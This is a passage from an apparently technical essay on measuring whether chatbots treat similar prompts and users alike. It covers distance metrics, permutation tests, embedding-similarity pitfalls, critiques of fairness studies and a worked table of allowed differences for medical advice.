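| Factual quality | Difference in the share of correct answers | Differences in tone, or in how harmful the errors are |
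| Embedding similarity | Similarity within and between sets of responses | Small changes in wording with large consequences |
| LLM judge's rating | Distance between the distributions of ratings | Whatever the judge overlooks or misjudges |

Refusal is probably the easiest to score, and factual quality is the most clearly connected to users' interests. But scoring factual quality requires questions with known answers, and many chatbot requests, such as asking for a story, have no correct answer.

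Responses can be compared without known answers by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a good one gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Rauba and colleagues compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They make the strong assumption that the embeddings preserve meaning as humans judge it. "Take 400 mg" and "take 4,000 mg" would probably have very similar embeddings, and two equally good stories might have very different ones.

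Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained models to reduce bias. One of their methods penalised any difference between a model's internal representations of two sentences that differed by a word. They warned that the model could learn to ignore that word, which would make it perfectly fair but its text less relevant, since a text about a baker should differ from one about an accountant. Their alternative penalised only differences related to sentiment.

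Similarity scores also need a passing threshold, like the one in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The right threshold depends on how much responses to the same prompt vary. If pairs of these responses have an average similarity of 0.80, most pairs would fail a threshold of 0.85 even if the chatbot treated every user the same.

An LLM judge is the most flexible option. Eloundou and colleagues had one rate responses on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone. The post-processing property covers randomised functions, so it applies even if the judge's ratings vary between runs, but only if the judge treats every response alike. The judge therefore can't be told who received which response. When the researchers did reveal this in a separate test for harmful stereotypes, the judge labelled almost any difference as harmful, and often did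 so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups solved the problem. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race.

Hiding the groups from the judge may not be enough if a response begins "Hi Ashley". A judge biased against that name could rate the response lower than an otherwise identical one that begins "Hi Anthony". The gap in ratings would correctly show that the texts differ, but only in the greeting. Testers can avoid this by removing names from the responses before the judge sees them.

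### How much of the difference is chance

So far the calculations have used exact probabilities, but a tester has only a sample of responses. Suppose a chatbot ignores the user's name and interprets "ece" as education exactly half the time. A tester collects 20 responses for Ashley and 20 for Anthony. The true distance is 0, but the two sets will contain the same number of education responses only about one time in eight. On average, the measured shares will differ by about 0.13.

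When the true distance is 0, this error can only make the chatbot look worse, because a distance can't be negative. The error shrinks slowly with more responses, to an average of about 0.06 with 100 per name and 0.02 with 1,000. It grows with the number of categories, so if the feature has 10 equally likely categories instead of two, the average measured distance with 20 responses per name is about 0.37. If we compared whole texts instead, all 40 responses would probably be different, and the measured distance would be 1 even if the prompts were identical.

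A same-prompt baseline directly measures how much difference to expect by chance. The tester sends an identical prompt, with the same user information and settings, in two batches of the same size as those in the real comparison, and calculates the distance between the batches. Repeating this many times shows how large the distance usually is when nothing has changed. For the GPT-2 comparison, with 1,000 continuations per prompt, chance alone would produce an average Earthmover distance of at most about 0.02, far below the measured 0.13. With only 20 continuations per prompt, chance might easily have produced a distance of 0.13.

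The baseline is better used for judging whether a measured distance is surprising than subtracted from it, because subtraction overcorrects when the true difference is large. If the true education rates were 65% and 35%, the average gap measured with 20 responses per name would be about 0.30, almost exactly the true difference. Subtracting the baseline of 0.13 would remove more than a third of it.

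Another approach, which Eloundou and colleagues use in their stereotype test, is to record the direction of each difference so that chance differences cancel. In their illustration, male and female names each produce education and engineering responses with equal probability. A random pair of responses then has a 25% chance of giving education to the woman and engineering to the man, which a judge might rate as a harmful stereotype, and a 25% chance of the reverse. They subtract the second rate from the first and get 0. With the percentages for Ashley and Anthony, the two rates would be 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6% and 0.52 × 0.05 = 2.6%. The difference is 43%, the same as the total variation distance.

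### Testing whether two sets of responses differ

A permutation test turns the idea of a baseline into a formal test without requiring any extra responses. If the name makes no difference, the labels "Ashley" and "Anthony" on the responses are arbitrary, and shuffling them should not matter. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the same number of responses for each name and calculate the distance between the two sets.
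2. Put all the responses together and divide them at random into two new sets of the original size.
3. Calculate the distance between the new sets, and repeat the random division many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the original one. With B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

Suppose that 1 of 20 responses for Anthony and 10 of 20 for Ashley are about education, which is close to the published percentages. The measured distance is 0.45. Randomly dividing these 40 responses into two groups of 20 produces a gap at least that large only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

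Rauba and colleagues adapt the test to responses that don't fall into categories. They calculate the similarity between every two responses to the original prompt, as the same-prompt baseline, and between each of those responses and each response to the changed prompt. The test then compares the two sets of similarities. With 20 responses per prompt, there are 190 similarities in the first set and 400 in the second, but they all come from the same 40 texts, so they are far from independent. The researchers therefore shuffle the responses and recalculate the similarities each time, rather than shuffling the similarities. They stress that a large p-value means only that the test found no difference in meaning that their similarity measure can detect, not that the two response distributions are the same.

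Gao and colleagues developed a similar test to find out whether companies that host open models have altered them. Their statistic adds the average similarity within each set of responses and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The measure of similarity that worked best counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time across several kinds of alteration. Tests that looked for exact matches between texts lost power quickly as responses grew longer, because exact matches became rare.

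In the summer of 2024, the same test found that 11 of 31 hosted versions of Llama models gave different response distributions from the models Meta had released. In a fairness test, if a tester collects all of Anthony's responses on Monday and all of Ashley's on Friday, and the company changes the model in between, the change will look like an effect of the name. Alternating between the two names avoids this.

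Two tests from 2025 compare narrower features. *You've Changed* compares psychological and linguistic features of texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for differences anywhere in a feature's distribution. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* compares the average entropy (roughly, the unpredictability of the words) of two sets of documents. Two sets could have the same average entropy and give opposite advice, so passing that test would be weak evidence of fairness. Running many such tests also raises the risk of false alarms. A tester who checks 20 features at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing differs.

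These tests check whether the true distance is 0, so they are appropriate only when d is 0. If the metric allows some difference, the tester needs a confidence interval for D, and has good evidence of a violation only if the whole interval lies above d. With 1 of 20 and 10 of 20 education responses, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, which is enough to show a violation if d is 0.1 but not if d is 0.3. To estimate the distance to within 0.05, the tester would need about 460 responses per name. If d is 0, no number of responses can prove that the pair satisfies the condition, because a small enough difference could always go undetected.

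## When two prompts count as similar

Whether a pair of prompts violates the Lipschitz condition depends as much on d, the distance between the prompts, as on the distance between the responses. If d is too small, a chatbot that answers both prompts correctly counts as unfair. If d is too large, the chatbot can treat two versions of the same request very differently and still pass. Several obvious metrics give distances that are too small for some pairs and too large for others.

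### Three hard pairs

The table gives three pairs of questions that a good metric should handle. (Warfarin is a blood thinner that interacts dangerously with some common painkillers.)

| Prompts | Words changed | Right answers | What d should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" | 1 | Vienna; Canberra | 1 |
| "Which painkillers are safe to take with warfarin?" and "Which painkillers are not safe to take with warfarin?" | 1 | Two different lists | 1 |
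| "What is the capital of Austria?" and "Which city is Austria's capital?" | 5 | Vienna for both | 0 |

The last column assumes that the scored feature is the answer itself and that D is total variation. If a chatbot always names the right capital, D between its answers for Austria and Australia is 1, so its correct answers would violate the condition if d between the two prompts were less than 1.

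The simplest metric is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Counted in words and divided by the length of the longer question, it is 0.17 for the two capitals, 0.11 for the painkillers and 0.83 for the paraphrase. This is almost the reverse of what a fairness test needs. A chatbot that is always right about the two capitals would violate the condition with an excess of 0.83. A chatbot that always answers "Vienna" to one wording of the Austria question but only 20% of the time to the other would pass, because its D of 0.8 is below the distance of 0.83.

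Edit distance ignores meaning. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) points out that it typically puts "The cat sat on a mat" closer to "The mat sat on a cat" than to "My cat sat on a rug".

### Similarity between embeddings

The usual way to address this problem is to measure distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, but this can place instructions with opposite meanings close together. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and an instruction to administer it. Their distance is therefore only 0.04, so a system that followed both instructions correctly would violate the condition with an excess of 0.96. The example comes from an audit of a safety check meant to catch rewritten instructions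 whose meaning had changed. The check raised an alarm only when the similarity fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 changes in meaning that Frias tried.

This happens partly because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change nearly all the words when they restate it. Frias compared reversals and restatements of 20 sentences using nine embedding setups, and the reversal was closer to the original in all 180 comparisons. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that two long sentences differing only in "may be" and "may very well be" had a similarity of 0.96, and that negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

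Embeddings do carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and restatements that shared the same number of words with the original, the reversal was further from it in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best setups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The samples were small, with ten pairs of each type, and only one person labelled them. Real users don't match their wording in this way, though, so the less favourable comparison is probably more relevant to a chatbot.

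Whether two prompts count as similar also depends on the embedding model. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity between "arm" and "upper extremity" was 0.41, 0.58 and 0.90 under three different models. The model that produced the 0.41 gave a higher score, 0.44, to "suspicion of tumour" and "metastasis", which mean very different things to a patient.

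Semantic caches test embedding metrics on a larger scale. To avoid running the model again, a cache stores earlier answers and reuses them for prompts whose embeddings are similar enough. In effect, it sets d to 0 for every pair of prompts above a similarity cutoff. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) examined 45,000 prompts and found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped heavily. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that with a cutoff of 0.70 on pairs of Quora questions, about 10% of the reused answers would not fit the new question.

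A better cutoff can't always fix this. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that if a prompt that needs a different answer scores at least as high for similarity as one that needs the same answer, every cutoff that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. The same applies to any d that rises with embedding distance. Suppose the two painkiller questions are closer together than the two wordings of the Austria question. If d is 1 for the painkillers, so that correct answers are allowed, it must also be 1 for the Austria pair, so the chatbot may answer one wording correctly and the other wrongly. If d is 0 for the Austria pair, it must also be 0 for the painkillers, and the chatbot has to list the same drugs as safe and as unsafe.

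Better embeddings would help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes retraining models on examples of negation and hedging, which improved their handling of negation. But a fix may not carry over to new text. Frias combined embedding similarity with a measure of word overlap, fitted the combination on one set of examples, and tested it on two others. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged meanings, so that guessing scores 50%) was 75% on one set and 53% on the other, which was written in a session with no access to the project's existing examples.

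### Entailment and model judgements

Another approach uses mutual entailment, which holds when each of two texts follows from the other. Questions are neither true nor false, so the definition has to be adapted for them. One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. This works for the questions about capitals, because "Vienna" answers both wordings of the Austria question but not the Australia question.

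The painkiller questions are harder because strict mutual entailment would put them at distance 0, yet a user who asked for the safe drugs and received the unsafe ones would be in danger. The distance would be 0 because a complete list of the safe painkillers also determines, by elimination, which ones are unsafe. The opposite problem arises with "Is ibuprofen safe to take with warfarin?" and "Is ibuprofen unsafe to take with warfarin?". The right answers begin with "no" and "yes", but the advice is the same. For these questions, d should be 0 if the scored feature is the advice and 1 if it is the first word.

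In practice, a tester would use a model trained to recognise entailment. Frias tried one on the rewritten instructions. On one set of examples, it scored a faithful rewrite better than one that changed the meaning 83% of the time, but on a separately written set it did so only 53% of the time, about the same as chance.

A tester could also ask a language model whether two prompts are similar. *InstCache* (2024) used DeepSeek V3 to judge, yes or no, whether pairs of user queries that a cache had matched were similar. A current model should judge all three pairs above correctly if the tester asks whether the same answer would be right for both prompts. This is better than asking whether the prompts are similar, because the two questions about capitals are similar in some sense. A yes or no answer allows only two distances. If the tester asks for a number from 0 to 1 instead, someone still has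 to establish that a distance of 0.3 means that the response distributions may differ by 0.3.

### Human judgements

Human raters can judge similarity too, but they need a clear question. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used a language model to remove references to groups such as Muslims from online comments, to test whether toxicity classifiers treated the original and edited comments alike. Raters scored similarity of meaning from 0 (changed beyond recognition) to 4 (no unnecessary changes). Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" scored 3. The researchers found similarity of meaning the hardest of their measures to define.

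They also asked whether the two comments should receive the same label, toxic or not toxic, and kept a pair only if the answer was yes. This question is closer to what d has to capture, because d describes how similarly two texts should be treated, and texts with nearly the same meaning can deserve different treatment.

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) changed the group mentioned in online comments and asked crowd workers whether a content moderation system should treat the two versions similarly. Nine workers judged each of 720 pairs. The majority said yes for 94% to 98% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers had generated them. In a separate random sample of 500 pairs that covered more groups, the figure was 78.8%. Workers often said no when "boys" became "Hindus" in a comment that began "You boys don't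 go fishing", because the new version could sound mocking.

Human labels are expensive, so the researchers trained a model to predict them from 5,490 labelled pairs. Its best balanced accuracy was 66.7%, and it identified fewer than half of the pairs that didn't deserve similar treatment. A current language model would probably do better, but the labels were also unreliable. The researchers collected two more opinions on 500 pairs that seemed likely to be mislabelled, and the majority opinion differed from the original label for 47% of them. The researchers suggest that experts and the people affected would disagree less than crowd workers do.

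### The circularity argument

The hard pairs suggest a more general objection to using the Lipschitz condition for prompts:

1. A good d is small only for prompts whose right answers are alike. Otherwise it counts correct answers as violations.
2. The wording of two prompts doesn't settle whether their right answers are alike.
3. So whoever builds d has to know the right answers.
4. Anyone who knows the right answers can check each response directly, without comparing pairs.
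5. So the condition is either impossible to apply or unnecessary.

The first two steps seem correct for factual questions, but the third is too strong. Knowing that two questions have the same answer requires much less than knowing the answer. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can still tell that "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and "Which city is Burkina Faso's capital?" have the same answer.

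A test also needs d only for the pairs it uses. The tester can choose pairs that have the same right answer by construction, such as one request in two wordings, or one request from users with different names. The tester then sets the distance to 0 for these pairs and to 1 for all others, which leaves the others unrestricted, as in the word-swap test of Garg and colleagues. Dorner and colleagues also measured fairness only on chosen pairs. They took the pairs that deserved similar treatment and calculated the share that a classifier labelled alike. This share was 82.1% for an ordinary toxicity classifier and 97.4% after training on the pairs their model had selected.

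Many requests, such as one for a cover letter, have no single right answer. A tester can't grade a letter against an answer key, but can still check whether two people with the same qualifications get equally good letters. Even for factual questions, two correct answers can differ in detail or politeness.

A chatbot that passes on the chosen pairs may still fail on others. Dorner and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier using swaps from a list of 50 identity terms. It gave both texts the same label in 98.3% of test pairs made from that list, but in only 87.3% of a wider set of pairs.

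Rewording a prompt can also change the best response. The answers to "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" and "how many paracetamols can i have" should give the same dose, but a number of tablets might help the second user more than a figure in grams. The tester can set d to 0 for the dose and higher for the style, following the earlier proposal to use a separate distance for each feature.

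The larger drawback is that d now takes only the values 0 and 1. The Lipschitz condition differed from a simple consistency check because the difference it permitted between responses grew with the difference between the inputs. If two users with credit scores of 640 and 660 ask about mortgages, the right advice may differ a little, and somebody has to decide how much. That decision requires knowing roughly what good advice would be, so the circularity argument still largely holds for intermediate distances.

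Taking d from the system under test is much worse. The cache built by Schroeder and colleagues decides whether two prompts match by running the model and checking whether its new response agrees with the stored one. That is reasonable for a cache, which is meant to reproduce the model's answers. As a fairness metric, it would amount to setting d(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)), and every chatbot would then satisfy the condition. Agreement with the model also doesn't make an answer correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) describes a reimplementation of this cache for AI agents in which 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong, mainly because the model's own answers were often wrong.

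### Whelan's test of GPT-2 and BlenderBot

Whelan (2024), in *Individual Fairness in Generative Text Models*, a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, applied the condition to generated text using a numerical distance between prompts. Earlier tests had assumed that sentences such as "I'm a proud white man" and "I'm a proud black man" were similar because they differed by one word. Whelan argued that history and society make them different in context, and that a metric should determine how different. The criterion was

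C × output distance ≤ input distance,

where C is a constant that makes the test stricter as it increases. With C = 1, this has the same form as the Lipschitz condition.

The prompts came from HolisticBias, a dataset of sentences about people. Whelan used 620 descriptors, such as "left-handed" and "wealthy", in four templates: "I love …", "I hate …", "I'm …" and "I'm proud to be …". Each descriptor appeared with three nouns (man, woman and individual, or their plurals), making 7,440 prompts. Whelan collected a response to each prompt from both GPT-2 and BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. Both models are now mainly of historical interest.

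Whelan scored each text in two ways, by perplexity and by sentiment. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, with lower scores for more predictable text. A separate classifier scored sentiment from 0 to 1 by how positive the text was. Whelan took the median score over the three nouns, then measured the distance between two texts as the absolute difference between their medians. Comparing every pair of descriptors gives 191,890 comparisons per template, or 767,560 across all four templates.

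For comparison, Whelan also ran an output-only test, which ignored the prompts and counted a violation whenever the output distance exceeded a fixed limit. Whelan chose the limits by hand after looking at the results, using 0.2 for sentiment, 15 for GPT-2's perplexity and 10 for BlenderBot's. Two responses with sentiment scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would fail the output-only test, because their difference of 0.3 is above 0.2. Under the full criterion with C = 1, the same responses would pass if their prompts' scores differed by 0.4 and fail if the prompts' scores differed by 0.1.

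With perplexity, BlenderBot's overall results looked similar under the output-only test and the full criterion, though the number of violations for individual descriptors changed a lot. In the "I'm …" template, "naturalized" had far fewer violations under the full criterion, and "lanky" had far more. With sentiment, the two tests often gave different results. For "I hate …", the output-only test found a significant number of violations for only one descriptor, because nearly all the responses were negative and so had similarly low positivity scores. The full criterion found many more because the prompts' scores were also close together, so even a small difference between responses could exceed the limit. Whelan concluded that the input distance added useful context, but questioned whether sentiment was a suitable metric.

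The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Including the prompts changes which pairs count as violations, but showing that the new list is better would require an independent judgement of which pairs the models had treated unfairly.

The main weakness is the metric, which defines distance as the absolute difference between two scores, so any two texts with the same score are at distance 0, however unrelated they are. If "I'm a retired man" and "I'm a Buddhist woman" both have a perplexity of 40, the criterion requires their responses to have equal perplexities. If the score is sentiment, our two questions about capitals would be at a distance near 0, and the two about painkillers probably would be too.

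These metrics can also hide the bias they are supposed to detect. Perplexity comes from the model under test. If the model assigns unusually high perplexity to a sentence about a minority group, the sentence's distance from other inputs increases, and the criterion allows the responses to differ more. A sentiment classifier that rates mentions of a group as negative has the same effect. Whelan called part of this problem a "Catch-22", because the sentiment model would have to be fair before anyone could use it to measure fairness.

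Each prompt received only one response, so the output distance compares two individual responses rather than two distributions of responses. There was no baseline for how much responses to the same prompt vary. If a tester sent GPT-2 the same prompt twice, the input distance would be 0, and almost any difference between the two responses' scores would count as a violation. Taking the median over three nouns doesn't solve this, because it combines single responses to three different prompts. The sample responses also show that GPT-2's outputs began by repeating the prompt, so the output scores partly measured the input.

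A single score also misses much of what matters in a response. BlenderBot replied to "I'm a heterosexual man" by saying it was sorry to hear that and asking about plans to come out of the closet. Measuring how positive or predictable this reply is would not capture what is wrong with it.

Finally, the word clouds that Whelan used can't show how the number of violations depends on C. In a word cloud, descriptors with more violations appear larger. Whelan compared clouds for C = 0.5, 1 and 2 and reported that for GPT-2, violations fell for descriptors such as "acne-ridden" as C increased. That is impossible if the responses stay the same, because raising C increases only the left side of the criterion. Every existing violation remains, and new ones may appear. The likely explanation is that word clouds usually show relative sizes. If a descriptor's count rises from 300 to 400 while the largest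 count rises from 300 to 600, the word shrinks. A table of counts for each value of C would have avoided the confusion.

### Metric-Fair Prompting

*Metric-Fair Prompting* also uses a numerical similarity metric, but to change a model's answers rather than test them. The test set was 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a US medical exam dataset. Software matched each question with the most similar one by comparing embeddings, then gave both to the language model Qwen3-14B in one prompt. The prompt told the model to identify the decisive clinical features, score each option, and prefer consistent answers when the two questions were similar. A question could appear in several pairs and receive conflicting answers, so another prompt asked the model to review any conflict and state its confidence.

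Accuracy rose from 68% with one question at a time to 84% with pairs. It is hard to know what caused this large improvement, because the method added a review step and a request to list clinical features as well as a second question, and the paper has no comparison with randomly chosen pairs. The paper also describes the results as "not always stable".

The example pairs show the same problem with embeddings. Two questions about the same drug trial summary had a similarity of 0.90, but one asked why a measurement was less precise in one group (a smaller sample) and the other asked which statistical test to use (analysis of variance). Two questions about car crash victims had a lower similarity, 0.83, although the right answer to both was a bruised heart. Any d that rises with embedding distance would require more similar answers for the trial pair than for the crash pair, even though the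 trial answers should differ.

The 84% measures accuracy, not how differently the model treats similar patients. The paper doesn't report a response distance for any pair or count violations. Even if it did, agreement between the answers would partly reflect the prompt, because the model saw both questions together and was told to be consistent. Patients ask a chatbot their questions in separate conversations, so a tester would have to send the questions separately to measure whether it treats patients alike.

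## When two users count as similar

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same request, and the only difference between them is one fact that it knows about each. As with prompts, d is 0 if that fact should not change the answer and 1 if the right answers may have nothing in common. Since d also depends on the task, the table below uses three requests:

- medical: "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?"
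- legal: "Can my employer make me work on Saturdays?"
- creative: "Write me a short story about a dragon."

### Eight facts and three requests

The distances apply to the substance of the answer. "Small" means that the answers should mostly agree, with d at perhaps 0.1 or 0.2.

| Fact that differs | Medical | Legal | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Dialect | Zero | Zero | Small: it might suit the narrator's voice |
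| Native language | Zero | Zero | Small: a learner may want an easier story |
| Age | Large: children need other doses, and older people face more risk | Large around 18, where employment law often changes | Large between a child and an adult |
| Stated expertise | Small: a nurse may need fewer warnings | Small: a lawyer may want the statute | Small: a novelist may want something less conventional |
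| Pregnancy | Large: ibuprofen can harm the baby late in pregnancy | Small: it may bring extra rights over working hours | Zero |
| Religion | Small: a fasting user may be unable to take it with food | Large: the law may protect a day of worship | Zero |
| Country | Small: pack strengths vary | Large: the law differs | Small: spelling and settings vary |

A user's name, dialect or native language doesn't affect whether ibuprofen is safe. A chatbot might reasonably use simpler words for someone still learning English, as long as the warnings stay the same. A difference in claimed expertise should add only a small distance between users, because expertise mostly affects how much detail is useful and anyone can claim to be a nurse.

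For age, d can't just be the number of years between two users. On the question about Saturdays, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may need opposite answers, while a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old probably need the same one. A tester also can't score each fact separately and add up the results, because religion matters to the legal answer only in countries that protect religious practice at work.

A rule that sets d to 0 whenever two users differ only in a protected characteristic would fail, because it would forbid a chatbot from warning only the pregnant user about ibuprofen. Wang (2025) makes a related criticism in *Identities are not Interchangeable* of research on fair machine learning, which has often measured racism, sexism, ageism and ableism in the same way.

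### Redundant encoding

Deleting a name that should make no difference may not prevent discrimination. Dwork and colleagues call this approach "fairness through blindness", and an appendix to their 2011 paper lists discriminatory practices that get around it. In blatant discrimination, a company checks whether someone belongs to a group and treats members worse. With redundant encoding, it uses another test that picks out nearly the same people. A well-known example is redlining, in which a lender refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. The group need not be a majority of the people refused, as long as its share among them is higher than its share of the whole population.

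This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about the encoding. Dwork and colleagues warn that months or years of online activity may reveal a person's group even after a website deletes the explicit record. They cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

Chatbot histories are at least as revealing. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked the open model Llama 3.3 70B to guess such facts from what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained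 most of the information about gender and country. The paper is unclear about whether place names stayed in the messages, which would make country much easier to guess. The model also made systematic errors, mistaking half of the women for men, partly because it associated technical topics with men.

Deleting more of the text would damage it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without "Portugal", the reader loses the hint that Alice is visiting Brazil and speaks the language.

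The Lipschitz condition avoids this problem because it restricts how the chatbot responds, regardless of what it can infer about its users. But the tester has to set d to 0 for differences in the proxies as well as in the name. Suppose a test changes "Anthony" to "Ashley" and leaves a long chat history in place. The responses might stay the same only because the history had already suggested a gender, so the new name added little information. Passing that test would be weak evidence that gender has no effect.

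Telling the model to disregard such cues may not be enough either. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found that removing a cue's signal from the model's internal activations often suppressed the cue's influence better than instructing the model to ignore demographics.

### When a proxy is also a reason

Some proxies also carry information that the user wants the chatbot to use, so d should not be 0 for every proxy. For example, one of two users might write in African American English ("we be having so much fun"). If both ask about ibuprofen, dialect is at most a proxy for race, and d should be 0. If both ask for a party invitation "that sounds like me", d should be large, because a chatbot that ignored dialect would serve one of them badly.

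Many requests fall between these two, and people disagree about them. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 people in the US whether suggested email replies should adapt to features of a message. Participants were more willing to have replies adapt to an informal style than to a name. For dialect, similar shares answered "never" and "always". The 14 people who said they spoke African American English were 21.6% more likely to want adaptation at least sometimes. Others worried that a machine using dialect would offend some people or suggest phrases they would never use. When participants wrote their own replies to messages in African American English, nearly all avoided imitating the dialect.

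A tester could therefore separate understanding a dialect from imitating it. For accuracy, d should be 0 between dialects, since everyone needs the chatbot to understand them equally well. For style, d could be small by default and large when a user asks the chatbot to write in their own dialect.

Dialect can also hint at a relevant fact. A user who writes in Nigerian English and asks about working on Saturdays may need to know Nigerian law, or may live in London. Guessing is risky. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested misidentified about a quarter of Nigerian users and half of Pakistani users, often as American or British. But a chatbot can ask where the user works, so the distance d between dialects can stay at 0 until the user replies. Asking also fits the idea of individualised justice, which holds that people deserve to be assessed on their own circumstances rather than by a rule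 derived from similar cases. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this idea to Aristotle.

### The case for treating groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating groups identically can be an error. For example, the compulsory draft in the US applies to men but not women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that groups should be treated the same.

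Their alternative has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups for half the questions and treats them alike for the other half. Four sets are factual. One factual question is whether a clothing store that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads might refuse to allow a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. The other four sets contain questions that depend on values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

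Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, out of 1,000, and let W be the number on which it favours one when it should treat them alike. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000, and contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model with A = 600 and W = 200 scores 0.6 and 0.75. Random guessing scores about 0.33 on both, and a model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness.

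The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models first gave the correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then answered that neither sex was.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, also scored poorly on most of the value-based sets. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured its difference awareness at 17% on harmful assumptions, 27% on offensive statements, 40% on cultural appropriation and 77% on affirmative action. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. When they had the model decide whether group membership mattered before answering, its affirmative action score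 rose to 90%.

That supports their explanation less than it seems to, because the model had mainly become more likely to favour a group, rather than better at telling when it should. The paper's overall accuracy figures imply that the share of equal-treatment questions it answered correctly fell from 44% to 14%. In the first step, it had judged group membership relevant to 97% of the questions, when it was relevant to only half.

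The exact scores also depend heavily on how the questions are presented. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats, which differed in how the options were labelled and whether the model answered before or after explaining itself. For a typical model and question set, the format accounted for about 90% of the variation in difference awareness between runs.

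The factual questions are enough to show that identical treatment can be wrong, whatever the exact scores. The value-based questions can't show this on their own, because someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the answer key. Wang and colleagues accept this and let testers choose the question sets that match their values. The researchers leave out medical differences, which include some of the clearest cases where identical treatment is wrong.

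Their questions compare groups named in a single prompt, but the same point applies to two users who send the same prompt. If a Muslim woman and a baseball fan each ask whether a store can ban their headwear, they need different answers. A task-specific metric can allow this by setting the distance d between the two users to 1.

### A worked table of distances

Suppose five women ask, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The scored feature is the main advice: take it, check with a professional first, or avoid it. The comparison user is 30 and not pregnant, and each of the others differs from her in one respect. These are possible distances, using total variation for D:

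| | Comparison user | Other dialect | Nurse | Aged 75 | 30 weeks pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparison user** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Other dialect** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Nurse** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Aged 75** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **30 weeks pregnant** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The zeros and ones are fairly easy to defend. The 0.3 reflects older people's higher risk of stomach bleeding, which means "check first" is more often the better advice for them, but 0.2 or 0.4 would be about as reasonable.

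The entries also have to fit together, because total variation obeys the triangle inequality:

D(M(x), M(z)) ≤ D(M(x), M(y)) + D(M(y), M(z)).

Suppose the tester mistakenly set the distance between the pregnant user and the user with the other dialect to 0.2. The comparison user must receive the same response distribution as the user with the other dialect, so the comparison user's distribution could differ from the pregnant user's by at most 0.2, even though the table lists their distance as 1. A chatbot that advised all three correctly would therefore violate the condition.

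Suppose the chatbot answers "take it" with probability 0.95 for the comparison user, 0.80 for the user with the other dialect and 0.60 for the 75-year-old, and otherwise answers "check first". The response distance between the comparison user and the user with the other dialect is 0.15. No distance is allowed for this pair, so the excess is also 0.15. The distance between the comparison user and the 75-year-old is 0.35, which exceeds the allowed 0.30 by 0.05.

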